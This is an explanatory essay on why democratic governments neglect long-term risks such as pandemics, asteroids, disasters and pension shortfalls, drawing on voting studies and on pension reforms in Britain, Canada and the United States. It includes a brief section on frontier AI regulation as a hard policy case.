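# Governing long-term risks when voters are not demanding action

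## What makes a risk easy for governments to neglect

Democratic governments have to decide how much to tax, spend and regulate now to guard against harms that may arrive decades later, or never. Climate change is the best-studied case, and others include pandemics, asteroid impacts and the cost of pensions in an ageing population. A *long-horizon risk* is a possible harm that would do most of its damage, or whose prevention would bring most of its benefit, after the next few elections. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) uses a longer threshold, reserving "long-term" for problems that last at least one human generation.

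Politicians who must win the next election sometimes leave long-term risks to their successors, a habit that political scientists call short-termism, but it is far from universal. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies and found that elected governments do sometimes accept sacrifices now for benefits later. This depends on conditions such as the intensity of electoral competition, the state of the economy and the role of organised groups in policy bargaining.

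### Late, widely shared, unnoticed

Three features can make a risk easy for governments to neglect, and each can occur without the others: the benefits of preventing it come late, those benefits are spread thinly across many people, and few voters think about the risk when they vote. Writers on the subject often treat these features as one, perhaps because climate change has had all three for much of its history.

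A pension reserve pays off late, but pensions are a familiar subject. In 1977 the US Congress raised the payroll tax that funds Social Security, the public pension scheme, to build up a surplus before the baby-boom generation retired. It was the largest single peacetime tax increase the country had seen, according to *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008), and it cost more than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year in its first four years. At the time, the surplus was projected to keep contribution rates steady until 2029. Workers and employers could see the tax they were paying, and the programme it funded was popular.

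A stockpile of masks and vaccines could be useful as soon as next winter, but it protects everybody a little and no group in particular, so no group has much reason to campaign for it. Attention to the danger also comes and goes, even when the benefits of a stockpile remain just as widely shared. Covid-19 became the top concern of voters worldwide once the virus was spreading rapidly (Good Authority, 2024), but after 2021 economic worries again ranked above it.

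Asteroid defence has public support but lacks attention. In *Americans' Views of Space*, Kennedy and Tyson (2023) asked 10,329 US adults to rate nine possible tasks for the space agency NASA. Monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth ranked first, with 60 per cent calling it a top priority and only 9 per cent calling it unimportant or undesirable. Yet a third of respondents had heard nothing about NASA in the past year. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office only in 2016, and estimated that it was tracking about 40 per cent of the dangerous objects (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). The cause of neglect is harder to isolate here than in the other two examples, because everyone shares the protection and a strike may be centuries away. But a survey of the sky produces a catalogue within years, and an uncatalogued object could arrive at any time, so delay alone does not explain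 the inattention.

Each feature calls for a different remedy. A thinly shared benefit needs somebody to organise the people who would gain from it, whereas an unnoticed benefit may need publicity or may do better without it. The scholars in Ogami's review disagree about why voters are reluctant to support policies whose benefits arrive late. Some attribute it to impatience, while others argue that voters mainly doubt whether the policy will work or whether the government will keep its word. If more voters are doubtful than impatient, a more believable promise will achieve more than appeals on behalf of future generations.

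### Policy investment

When a government acts despite these obstacles, the usual term for what it does is *policy investment*, which comes from the political scientist Alan Jacobs. It means a policy that imposes costs on society now in return for larger social benefits later. Jacobs starts from Harold Lasswell's definition of politics as who gets what, when and how, and complains that scholars had studied every part of it except the "when".

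Suppose a government cuts pensions this year and uses the savings to cut this year's taxes. A second government makes the same cut but uses the savings to pay down public debt, which lowers interest payments for decades. Pensioners lose the same amount in both countries, but the first government has moved resources from pensioners to taxpayers, while the second has moved them from the present to the future.

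The pension reforms of Britain and the United States differ in this way. Scholars had usually ranked Margaret Thatcher's 1986 reform among the most radical in rich countries, because it would roughly halve spending on the state's earnings-related pension by 2033. But the cuts took full effect only in 2010, and the losers were future pensioners. The only part of the reform with an upfront cost, an option to move into private pensions, came to about £1 billion over five years and was projected to save contributors only 0.1 percentage points of payroll tax forty years later. Jacobs calls this pattern *delayed redistribution*, in which one group escapes a future burden because another group will carry it. The American reforms of 1977 and 1983 left benefits largely intact but made people pay early, so they were bolder than Britain's about when losses fell, though less bold about who bore them.

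Organised groups generally prefer delayed redistribution, since it solves their own future problem at someone else's expense. This is one reason governments rarely invest for the long term. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs combines it with two others, voters' scarce attention and the difficulty of predicting a policy's effects.

*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) extends investment in this sense beyond public spending to the regulation of private conduct that affects long-term outcomes. A building code for earthquake zones would count, as would a rule that companies test a product before selling it. But the return on prevention is hard to show, because nobody can point to an accident that a safety rule prevented, whereas a pension fund can publish its balance every year.

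### Support is not salience

*Salience* is how much an issue weighs in what people think about and how they vote, as distinct from what they say they favour when someone asks. The word came from scholars of voting, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the model behind it. A voter $i$ judges a candidate by the distance between them on each issue $j$:

$$U_i = a + B\sum_j b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|^x + u_i$$

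Here $U_i$ is how much the voter likes the candidate, $S_{ij}$ is the voter's position and $Q_j$ is the candidate's. $B$ is negative, so the voter likes the candidate less the further apart their positions are, and $x$ allows large disagreements to count disproportionately more. The constant $a$ and the term $u_i$ account for everything else. The salience weights $b_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each voter.

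An opinion poll about asteroids measures $S$, but a politician needs to know $b$. If a voter gives asteroids a weight of 0.01 and the economy a weight of 0.4, and $x$ is 1, a candidate ten points away from the voter on asteroids loses a quarter as much goodwill as one who is a single point away on the economy. Because the weights sum to 1, an issue can also lose salience when another becomes more pressing, even if nothing about the first issue has changed.

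Pollsters have three main ways to estimate these quantities. The simplest is to ask whether people favour a policy, and perhaps how strongly. Respondents can answer without giving anything up, and they can call every item on the list a top priority.

The second is an open question, which Gallup introduced in the 1930s: what is the most important problem facing the country today? Respondents have to name the issue themselves, so their answers are closer to what is on their minds. The question's flaw, in Wlezien's analysis, is that it mixes how much people care about an issue with how badly things are going. In American data for 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose when leading economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose with public dislike of Russia. Replacing "problem" with "issue" hardly helps, because Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most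 important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings draw strikingly similar answers. The question is therefore seriously biased against long-term risks. A disaster that has not happened yet hardly counts as a "problem", so it will score near zero even among people who would weigh it heavily in the right circumstances.

*Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that gives an idea of the size of the effect. In September 2009, the researchers randomly assigned each of 906 Americans one of four wordings of the question.

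| Wording | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, supposing nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

In a separate telephone survey, 76 per cent wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into problems of the last kind, a concern that the standard question failed to measure. That concern still may not have moved votes, because an election campaign resembles the first wording much more than the fourth. A low score on the open question can also mislead, because even the most common answer can score low. In the surveys behind the Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground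 and Partisan Splits*, which ran from 2023 to 2025, inflation was the most common answer, but only 6.1 to 7.5 per cent of respondents gave it.

The third method infers an issue's importance from how people choose between candidates. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, showed British respondents pairs of fictional candidates, each with a bundle of positions, and asked which they preferred. If people keep picking the candidate who agrees with them on one issue, whatever else is in the bundle, that issue is important to them. The study found a strong latent division over the death penalty, which British parties hardly ever discuss. An issue scores high on this measure only if people strongly dislike positions that many of their fellow citizens hold. Hardly anyone opposes watching for asteroids, so asteroid monitoring would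 score low even if voters would turn fiercely against a candidate who proposed to stop it.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared ways of measuring how strongly people feel about policies. Some respondents got 100 credits to spend on votes for or against ten policies. One vote on a policy used one credit, two used four and three used nine, so expressing strong opinions used up the credits quickly. Others answered ordinary favour-or-oppose scales, with or without a follow-up question about personal importance. Everyone then had a chance to act, for instance by donating to a gun-control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The ordinary scales did reasonably well at identifying the people who acted on their opinions. Adding the importance question improved the results, and the credit system gave the most consistent improvement. This is good evidence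 that the intensity of opinions can be measured, though donating during a survey is quite different from voting in an election.

### Getting a policy adopted and keeping it in force

A government can pass a policy against a distant risk and still fail to prevent the harm, because the policy has to stay in force until the harm would have occurred. The 1983 Social Security law imposed tax rises and benefit cuts worth over half a per cent of GDP in the years to 1989. It then relied on decades of taxes well above what current benefits required. Every later Congress would have to leave that arrangement alone despite having plenty of other uses for the money. Economists call the general problem *time inconsistency*. The plan that is best to announce today may no longer be the best one to carry out later, and people who foresee this will not believe the announcement.

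The political scientist Thomas Hale defines *long problems* as those whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. In *Governing long problems*, an interview with Maertens (2024), Hale names three obstacles to governing them. First, the people who will suffer most do not exist yet, so others have to guess at their interests and speak for them ("shadow interests"). Second, institutions durable enough to have an effect fall out of step with the problem as it develops ("institutional lag"). Third, action has to begin before the effects are felt, when uncertainty is high and salience is low (the "early action paradox"). The third obstacle favours obstruction because the costs of acting now are known and the benefits are not, according to *Long Problems*, a review of Hale's book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

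Hale describes an asymmetry between advocates of long-term policy and their opponents, in a passage Milan reproduces in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*. An advocate must first see some value in an obscure cause that promises no quick win. The advocate must then persuade allies to put it ahead of their more urgent business, force it onto a crowded agenda, defeat or buy off the opposition, and defend the result indefinitely. Opponents need to win only once, at any stage, to stop the process.

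This is a convincing description of how policies are adopted, but it needs some qualification. Opponents who defeat a bill may face it again in the next session. Once it becomes law, they need a majority to repeal it, and the hurdles that slowed its advocates now protect it. More opportunities to block a policy also don't always mean less investment. Power over pensions was much more dispersed in the United States than in Britain under Thatcher, yet the United States made the larger investment. The asymmetry is most harmful where a lapse does lasting damage. A country that neglects its pension reserve for five years can raise contributions in the sixth, but carbon dioxide emitted in those five years stays in the air for generations.

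### Why frontier AI is a hard case

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers fear harms such as large-scale misuse and the loss of human control over autonomous systems. Frontier AI poses most of the difficulties for long-term policy described above, and a few of its own.

A risk is easier to neglect when its timing is uncertain. The officials who planned the American pension reserve knew roughly when the baby boomers would retire because that generation had already been born. Nobody has a comparable timetable for harm from AI, and researchers who warn of extreme harm disagree about how it would come about. AI may not even be a long problem in Hale's sense, since the damage could arrive during the term of the government that ignored it. *Radical Optionality* describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which may stifle innovation or lock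 in bad rules if they act too early and may miss their chance if they act too late. Waiting for better information is risky because the expertise and institutions needed to regulate well take a long time to build.

A risk is also easier to neglect when the costs of reducing it fall on a few organised groups. Millions of workers and employers shared the American payroll tax. A rule that requires testing, delays a release or limits the training of new AI models would first impose costs on the few rich companies that build them, while protecting everyone. Jacobs observes that organised groups follow the distant effects of policy much more closely than the average voter does, and here the best-informed groups include the companies that would pay. Not all of them will necessarily resist, since a rule that also binds competitors can suit a company well. But they will know what each clause costs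 them, while most of the public will not, however worried people say they are.

A risk is also easier to neglect when it changes faster than the law. Hale's example of institutional lag is the UN climate regime, which still uses a 1992 definition of industrialised countries. A law that bases its duties on what current AI models can do could become as outdated in a couple of years, possibly before its main provisions take effect. Legislators can write the law loosely and provide for regular revision, but its supporters have to win again at every revision.

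## Whether elections punish or reward prevention

An incumbent who wants to win the next election can treat a policy against a distant risk as a bet. Let $q$ be the chance that voters see the policy's benefit and credit the incumbent for it before they next vote, $v$ the votes gained if that happens, and $c$ the votes lost to the policy's cost. The bet is worth taking if

$$qv > c$$

Politicians care about other things too, so this is only one pressure on them, but it can be severe. Suppose a river has a 1-in-30 chance of flooding a town in any year, and the mayor is thinking of building a flood wall. The chance of at least one flood during a four-year term is $1-(29/30)^4$, or about 13 per cent. If voters give credit only when the wall has held back a flood, then to break even on average the mayor must gain nearly eight votes after a flood for each vote lost over the wall's cost. If the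 wall takes two years to build, the chance drops below 7 per cent and the mayor needs about fifteen. The wall may well save fifteen times its cost over its lifetime, but in at least 87 terms out of 100 it will not have held back a flood by election day.

Successful prevention tends to destroy the evidence that it was necessary. Even when a flood comes, a wall that works perfectly keeps the streets dry, and some residents will conclude that the water was never going to reach them. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, give the example of a floodgate. If it blocks all the water, nobody can tell whether there would have been a flood, but if it lets a harmless trickle past, people can see that it was needed. The paper describes a similar problem in California. After the 2019 wildfires, the public demanded to know why the state had done so little controlled burning. If the state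 now burns more and no wildfires follow, critics can call the programme excessive.

*Relief*, meaning help after a disaster, does not have this difficulty, because everyone knows the disaster happened and people who receive a cheque know they received it.

The example assumes that voters give credit for prevention only after a disaster. If they instead rewarded the mayor as soon as they heard about the wall, $q$ would depend on publicity rather than the weather. Election results suggest that voters don't do this, although surveys suggest that they would like to.

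### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009), which compared federal disaster spending in American counties with their votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In the study, relief spending consists mostly of direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending covers prevention in the broad sense, including flood-control works, firefighter training and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, while the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

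For each county and election, the study related the vote share of the president's party to relief and preparedness spending per head over the previous three years, disaster damage, and the party's vote share in the previous election. It also gave each county and each election year its own baseline. A county that always floods, or always votes Republican, is therefore compared with itself, and a national swing against the president does not distort the results.

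Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra then looked for the reason. Flood projects that began and ended within a single presidential term did no better than others, which suggests the problem was not that a later president got the credit. Relief spending in the year before the election had much the same effect as relief over three years, so voters were not responding only to the most recent spending. Larger projects, which ought to be easier to notice, won no extra votes. The recipient did matter, since relief paid to individuals won votes while relief spent collectively, for example on clearing debris, did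 not. Voters might also reward preparedness grants to their own households, but only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending took that form, too little to tell.

This design measures gratitude much better than resentment. Taxpayers across the country pay for a levee in one county, and the election-year baselines absorb any national anger about taxes. The study is therefore good evidence that $qv$ was close to zero for the president's party, but it provides little evidence about $c$.

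Administrations behaved as if they understood the incentive. A county received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of its vote that the president's party had won at the previous election, after adjusting for damage. Preparedness spending did not vary with the vote in this way.

The paper is also the origin of a much-repeated figure, that a dollar of preparedness saves about fifteen dollars of damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the following term by 0.105 per cent. Across the country, the extra spending came to about $6.7 million and the avoided damage to $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar in a single term. They then assumed that the protection wears out at 6 per cent a year and discounted future savings at 4 per cent a year. Over a four-year term those rates compound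 to 26 and 17 per cent, so the value of all future savings is

$$\frac{\$7.37}{(1.17 \times 1.26)-1} \approx \$15$$

The estimate is less certain than its popularity suggests. If we take the standard error of the 0.105 at face value, the 95 per cent range for the final figure is about $3 to $27, though even $3 is a good return on a dollar. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project in the queue would probably return less.

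Researchers agree less about how the disaster itself affects an incumbent. *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* (Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) reports that some studies find voters punish officials indiscriminately after a disaster, while others find voters take relief efforts into account. *Make it Rain?* (Gasper and Reeves, 2011) found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded more strongly to what those officials did about it.

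*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that voters can be rational when they punish an incumbent after a storm, because a shock gives them a chance to learn something new about the person in office. They can learn, for example, how well the incumbent had prepared. Arceneaux and Stein studied a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents they surveyed believed that government policy had left their neighbourhood either better or worse prepared, and these beliefs were associated with opposition to the mayor. Voters may therefore hold politicians responsible for prevention, though mainly when it has failed.

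### Why careful voters might punish a politician who spends

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, meaning unwilling to pay for protection before a disaster happens. Rational voters can behave the same way. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model an election in which voters do not know politicians' motives.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that two in every ten politicians are self-interested. They have friends in the construction business and want to build flood walls whether or not anybody needs them. The other eight are honest and would build only when a wall is worth the money, which is half the time. Voters can see a wall going up but cannot judge whether it is worthwhile. Out of ten incumbents, four honest ones and both self-interested ones will build, so a voter who sees a wall puts the chance that the incumbent is self-interested at one in three. For an untried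 challenger, the chance is one in five. The wall will stand whoever wins, so a rational voter considers only whom to trust with the next budget and picks the challenger.

An honest incumbent who foresees this and cares enough about staying in office will leave the wall unbuilt even when the town needs it. A self-interested incumbent who values another term more than one contract will do the same. Voters know that useful projects are going undone, but replacing the incumbent will not help because the challenger would face the same suspicion. If a politician did build, voters would suspect a private motive, since those with friends to enrich have the most to gain from taking the risk. Gailmard and Patty set out to explain this outcome, in which voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, re-elect them at very high rates, and would punish any who spent more. Relief arouses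 less suspicion because anyone can see the damage it is meant to address.

In Fishman and Klunover's model, voters are instead unsure whether the incumbent is competent. A disaster will strike with probability $p'$ unless the incumbent acts. A competent incumbent knows $p'$, while an incompetent one knows only the average risk, $p$. Voters want action when the risk is above average. If the incumbent acts, there is a probability $y$ that voters won't see evidence of whether action was necessary, as when a floodgate blocks all the water.

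Suppose first that voters look only at whether the decision now seems right. An incumbent who does nothing survives if no disaster comes, which has probability $1-p'$. An incumbent who acts survives if the evidence stays hidden, or if it comes out and shows that the danger was real, so the chance of survival is $y+(1-y)p'$. Acting is the safer choice when

$$p' > \frac{1-y}{2-y}$$

If the truth always comes out, $y$ is 0 and the threshold is one half. The incumbent then ignores any disaster that is less likely than not, even if voters would want protection against a risk of one in ten. If the truth never comes out, the threshold falls to zero and the incumbent acts against almost any risk. Politicians are thus protected when successful prevention is invisible, because nobody can prove that the money was wasted.

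That result is the opposite of the usual complaint about prevention, and it depends on voters giving the incumbent the benefit of the doubt. In the model, they do so because competent incumbents act when the danger is high, so voters take the decision to act as a sign of danger. Voters who are hostile to preventive action from the start may not give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt, and the result can then fail.

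Voters can make matters worse if they also try to work out whether the incumbent is competent. The model then has only two stable outcomes, one in which every incumbent acts and one in which none does. In both, competent incumbents ignore what they know about the risk. Incompetent incumbents cannot tell one year's risk from another's, so they always make the same choice. If they always act, voters see acting as a sign of incompetence, and every incumbent avoids it.

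Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model distrust the spender, and a laboratory experiment suggests that real people can react this way. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline had some players act as leaders who knew the cost of preventing a simulated disaster and could exaggerate it to the others. The other players then decided how much real money to contribute. They trusted leaders less and contributed less in rounds where the leaders could benefit if people overpaid. The game involved thirty students in groups of five, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, so it is evidence that distrust can reduce support for prevention, but it doesn't measure how often this decides elections. Andrews suggests committing prevention money to named projects in advance, and cites an Oklahoma mayor who gave few details when raising funds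 and was able to embezzle four million dollars.

### What people say they want

When researchers ask people directly, most favour prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness.

The median respondent was asking for a radical change in federal policy. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which left preparedness with about 3 per cent of the total. Bechtel and Mannino describe their subject as mass opposition to long-term investment, and emphasise that respondents gave preparedness significantly less than half, but an even split is an odd benchmark when actual spending was so far from it.

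Information changed respondents' answers somewhat. Those who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparedness than those who had not. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference, whether the researchers relied on respondents' own accounts or on records of damage where they lived. The most patient third of respondents gave only about $2 million more than the least patient third.

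Doubt may be a bigger obstacle than impatience. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, report an experiment in which people discounted delayed policy benefits largely because they were uncertain whether the benefits would arrive. They later found that support for long-term reforms also depends on whether people trust the public bodies that would carry them out. These findings fit the models, in which suspicious voters may value the flood wall highly and still doubt the person who proposes it.

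A second experiment by Bechtel and Mannino gives reason to be cautious about trusting such answers. They described a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage and randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was 63 on a 100-point scale at the highest price and less than five points higher at the lowest. A sevenfold difference in price should probably matter more to people who expect to pay for the dam.

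*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether such support is real. It surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents still favoured prevention after reading reasons on both sides, rating putting prevention first at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 and putting relief first at 0.55.

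Many respondents thought of prevention before the researchers mentioned it. When asked what came to mind about disaster spending, 30 per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent brought up relief. The Covid-19 pandemic may have inflated the results a little, since support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between the two surveys while support for more relief fell by 3.0. But respondents in 2023 still put prevention first.

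To test whether people would reward a politician, the survey also asked respondents to rate imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had refused to do so to avoid the taxes and cuts. Increasing prevention spending raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. These figures take account of $c$, at least hypothetically, because respondents knew about the taxes and cuts.

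To check the surveys against real votes, Gilens and colleagues searched for state ballot measures devoted solely to preventing or preparing for natural disasters. They found twelve between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had referred eleven of these to voters at general elections, and voters passed 82 per cent of the eleven, compared with 75 per cent of all measures referred this way over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average. Legislatures also choose what to put on the ballot and may wait until a recent disaster makes passage more likely. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that voters dislike paying for prevention. In 2006, 64 per cent of Californians backed a $4.1 billion flood-protection bond, including 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which would not benefit directly from most of the work.

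### Do voters know whom to thank?

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Voters in the governor experiment learn exactly what the incumbent did, which sets $q$ to 1, so the experiment measures what remains of $v$ after the costs. The county study measures $qv$ in real elections, where hardly anyone may have heard of the spending. If $q$ is close to zero, even voters who are eager to reward prevention will rarely do so. A ballot measure avoids this problem because voters judge a named policy directly and don't need to know which politician deserves the credit.

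| Evidence | Type | What voters could know | Response to prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Votes for president | Whatever reached them | No reward |
| Gilens and colleagues, ballot measures | Votes on a policy | The policy, named on the ballot | Passed about as often as other measures |
| Gilens and colleagues, imaginary governors | Stated preference | Who spent what, and how they paid | Larger reward than for relief |
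| Bechtel and Mannino | Stated preference | The choice between two uses of a budget | Median share of 48% |

Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and a little field evidence supports it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency FEMA ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in deciding how to prepare. This made the prevention work highly visible. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, although they could not rule out other causes. The programme also shows that the benefits of prevention can come too late to help the party that funded it. Observers credited Project Impact with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, which struck a month after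 the Democrats had left the White House and on the day the new administration cancelled the programme.

However, ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. If voters merely failed to notice preparedness, the largest projects should have earned at least some votes, and they earned none. The result for collective relief is even harder to explain by ignorance, because debris removal is visible and follows an event that everyone has heard of, yet it won the president's party no votes. Perhaps residents credited the mayor instead. But it may also be that a benefit shared by the whole town seldom changes a vote, however well people understand it, and most prevention provides this kind of benefit.

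The governor experiment probably puts $v$ too high, because respondents who know only a few facts about an imaginary governor have to give those facts a lot of weight. In a real campaign, voters weigh the same facts against the economy, the parties and everything else. Concern can fade even where the danger is obvious. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. The later question allowed one answer instead of two, which exaggerates the fall but surely does not account for all of it.

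Newer work on climate adaptation suggests that voters can notice a policy and still not reward it. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examines California's temporary bans on insurers refusing to renew home policies in wildfire-prone areas. It compares how votes changed in areas with and without the bans, and finds no overall gain for incumbents. Incumbents gained modestly where residents had previously had little trouble with insurance, but not where the trouble was chronic. Surveys showed that people in the worst-affected areas already had a more negative and more settled opinion of the governor. The study's proposed explanation is that voters judge a measure by whether it seems sufficient for a recurring problem. The bans do not make houses less likely to burn, so this is only indirect evidence about prevention. If this explanation is right, politicians who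 wait until a risk has become a grievance will get less credit for dealing with it.

None of these studies finds that voters punish prevention. The county data show indifference. Respondents in the governor experiment rewarded higher spending on prevention even when it meant higher taxes, and the risk of corruption was not among the reasons they found most persuasive for preferring relief. These results count against Gailmard and Patty's prediction, though not decisively. The governor in the experiment was imaginary and had no ties to construction firms that could make respondents suspect corruption. And if real politicians avoid conspicuous spending because they expect punishment, researchers will have few chances to observe it.

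Politicians may overestimate the electoral risk of prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022, summarised by Gilens and colleagues) told people what their state spent on disasters and how much damage it had suffered. On average, respondents thought spending on both preparedness and relief should be about six times higher. But state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness, and gave more weight to constituents' support for relief. In Canada, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) found that local politicians supported long-term investment more if they believed voters could think beyond the short term.

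Nicholas Short, who co-wrote *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, has since urged state and local officials to be bolder. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he tells them that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Those conditions are demanding, and suspicious voters find it hard to check whether spending is wasteful. But an official who mistakes the public's silence about prevention for hostility is setting $c$ too high, and will turn down projects that voters would have accepted.

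## What lets governments act without public pressure

If voters neither reward nor punish a policy against a distant risk, a government is free to adopt it but still needs a reason to do so. Jacobs's theory of policy investment is the most developed account of where that reason comes from. It is based on a history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions are a useful case because their accounts show the trade-off between present and future. A government can collect only enough to pay this year's pensioners, which is called pay-as-you-go, or it can collect more and save the difference.

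### Three conditions

In Boston's summary of the theory, governments are most likely to invest when three conditions hold at once. One is *electoral safety*, meaning that politicians can impose a burden now without expecting to lose office over it. This safety can come from a split opposition, an inattentive public, or a crisis that makes sacrifice look unavoidable. Jacobs regards some such protection as necessary but not sufficient, because a safe government can use its freedom for any purpose.

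Those in charge must also expect the policy to succeed. They have to believe both the forecasts and the promise that later governments will leave the savings alone. That confidence usually requires some agreement among party leaders, officials and experts.

The theory's final condition is that the government has the institutional capacity to deal with the organised groups that would bear the cost. For example, an employers' federation that expects its pension costs to climb for thirty years could accept a higher contribution now to avoid a much higher one later. But delayed redistribution, here a cut in benefits for people who will retire in thirty years, would cost employers nothing today. If their allies run the government and nobody else can block a bill, employers will hold out for the cut. If unions and pensioners can block it, employers must either pay now or pay more later, and paying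 now may be the better deal. A system with many *veto points*, places where somebody can stop a bill, can therefore encourage investment by blocking the cheaper option.

### Britain in 1986: safe, determined and still unable to invest

Margaret Thatcher's government first proposed a much bolder pension reform than the one it eventually passed. Its consultation paper would have abolished the state's earnings-related pension for anyone retiring after 2010 and required everybody to pay into an employer's scheme or a personal pension instead. This would have been a true policy investment, because the state would still have owed the pensions people had already earned while current contributions went into private accounts. The plan would have cost the Treasury £1 billion in the first year alone and saved £26 billion a year, at 1985 prices, by 2033.

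The government had little to fear from voters. It had an overwhelming majority, the economy was strong, and two rival parties split the left-wing vote under an electoral system that puts a divided side at a disadvantage. Trade unions and welfare groups objected but could not stop the bill.

Employers, who were allies of the Conservatives, did have the means to resist the reform. It would have immediately raised payroll taxes by three percentage points for firms that ran their own pension schemes. Employers stood to gain in the long run, because without reform, contributions for the state scheme would rise from 2 per cent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 per cent in 2033. They still opposed it, and this strengthened the position of the Treasury, which had disliked the upfront cost from the start. The cabinet settled for the delayed benefit cuts that became law and made personal pensions voluntary.

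Jacobs argues that employers had no reason to pay for an investment because they knew they could get the benefit cuts. Thatcher had wanted private savings to maintain pensioners' incomes, so the outcome was not her first choice. But the investment was also a mediocre bargain for employers, which may be a simpler explanation. Workers and employers split the contribution equally, so the employers' half would have risen by only about 4.3 points over four decades, and avoiding that rise meant paying three points at once. Some firms might have rejected this even if benefit cuts had been impossible.

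### Canada in 1998: a deal that nobody wanted first

In the mid-1990s, actuaries projected that the Canada Pension Plan's contribution rate would have to rise from 5.6 per cent of earnings to 14.2 per cent by 2030. The federal finance department raised the alarm, although the plan was in no danger of missing a payment soon. The governing Liberals were electorally safe because the right had split, much as a split on the left had protected Thatcher.

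Changing the plan effectively required the consent of both Ontario and Quebec. Ontario's Progressive Conservative government was close to business and wanted benefit cuts and a permanent 10 per cent ceiling on contributions. Quebec's governing party, which had ties to the labour movement, rejected most cuts and wanted contributions to rise gradually instead. Each government was trying to protect its own supporters by making somebody else pay later.

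In 1998 Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise the pension contribution rate to 9.9 per cent within six years, trim benefits modestly and invest the surplus in a reserve fund. Contributors would pay up to 4.3 percentage points more, but the projected rate for 2030 would fall by the same amount. According to a study for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think-tank, the fund held about $41 billion in 1994 and was expected to reach as much as $145 billion by 2005.

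The American reforms of 1977 and 1983 followed the same course under more pressure. Business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts, while unions and many Democrats wanted to use general taxation to help fund pensions. Each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other. The main option left was an early rise in the payroll tax, which both sides accepted because the pension scheme would otherwise have run out of money.

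These cases are good evidence of how electorally safe governments use their freedom, but not of how much safety a government needs, because Jacobs deliberately chose episodes in which politicians already had some protection. The American cases are also an imperfect guide to neglected risks, because a looming default in a popular programme was front-page news. Canada is the better precedent, since officials acted on a forecast of harm that was still decades away.

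### Will later governments keep their hands off the money?

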